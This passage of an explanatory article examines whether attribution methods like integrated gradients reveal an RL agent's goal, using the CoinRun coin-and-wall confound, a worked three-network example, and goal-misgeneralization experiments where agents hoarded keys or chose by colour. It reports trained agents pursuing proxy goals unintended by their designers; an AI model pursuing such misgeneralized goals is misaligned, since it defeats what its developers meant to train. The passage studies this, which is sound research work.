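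Nobody appears to have published these comparisons for the 2020 network, although its weights are public, as are those of a network trained on the Procgen version. The agents trained with different shares of random coins would allow a harder test. A researcher could analyse an agent trained with no random coins and one trained with 2%, using only frames from ordinary levels, and try to tell which one follows the coin. If the attributions look the same, they don't reveal the agent's goal.

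### Why the original attribution wasn't false

In the ordinary game, a coin on the screen signaled that success was near, and so did the long wall that always appeared with it. A network can use both signals, and a positive score for the coin can correctly describe how the network used the coin on those frames.

Suppose that $c = 1$ when the coin is in view, $w = 1$ when the end wall is in view, and both are 0 otherwise. Consider three possible networks:

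$$F_A = 0.5 + 0.2c + 0.2w \qquad F_B = 0.5 + 0.4cw \qquad F_C = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

| Frame | $F_A$ | $F_B$ | $F_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin without wall | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall without coin | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *Coin's score when both are present* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Training produces only the first two kinds of frame, and all three networks give the same output on them. Researchers can use integrated gradients to find that $F_C$ doesn't use the coin, which they can't learn from the outputs alone. But the coin gets the same score in $F_A$ and $F_B$, even though $F_A$ responds to a coin anywhere and $F_B$ responds to it only beside the wall. To distinguish these two networks, researchers need a frame with one object without the other, which they can get by editing the image or moving the coin in the game.

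The positive attribution in the 2020 network was evidence that the coin contributed to the value estimate in ordinary levels, but not that it would contribute elsewhere, let alone that the policy would steer towards it. Attributing the policy's logits instead would have brought the analysis closer to the agent's behaviour, but the same ambiguity would have remained, because moving right was almost always a good way to reach both the coin and the wall.

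### Other objects with more than one meaning

Useful objects can also receive credit without being the source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so finding another key nearly always helped. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. A positive attribution for keys would have been accurate in training, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent would keep collecting keys when they were no longer useful.

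Even a correct label for an object may not show which of its properties matters to the agent. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The agent seems to prefer colour over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a simpler explanation. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line was clearly correlated with its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Yellow pixels are bright in both the red and green channels, so a network can detect a yellow line through either one. Which channel it uses can depend on the random seed. If it uses green, it will respond to the yellow gem but barely to the red line. Training examples would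 show yellow lines for agents using either channel, so a researcher would give their directions the same name.
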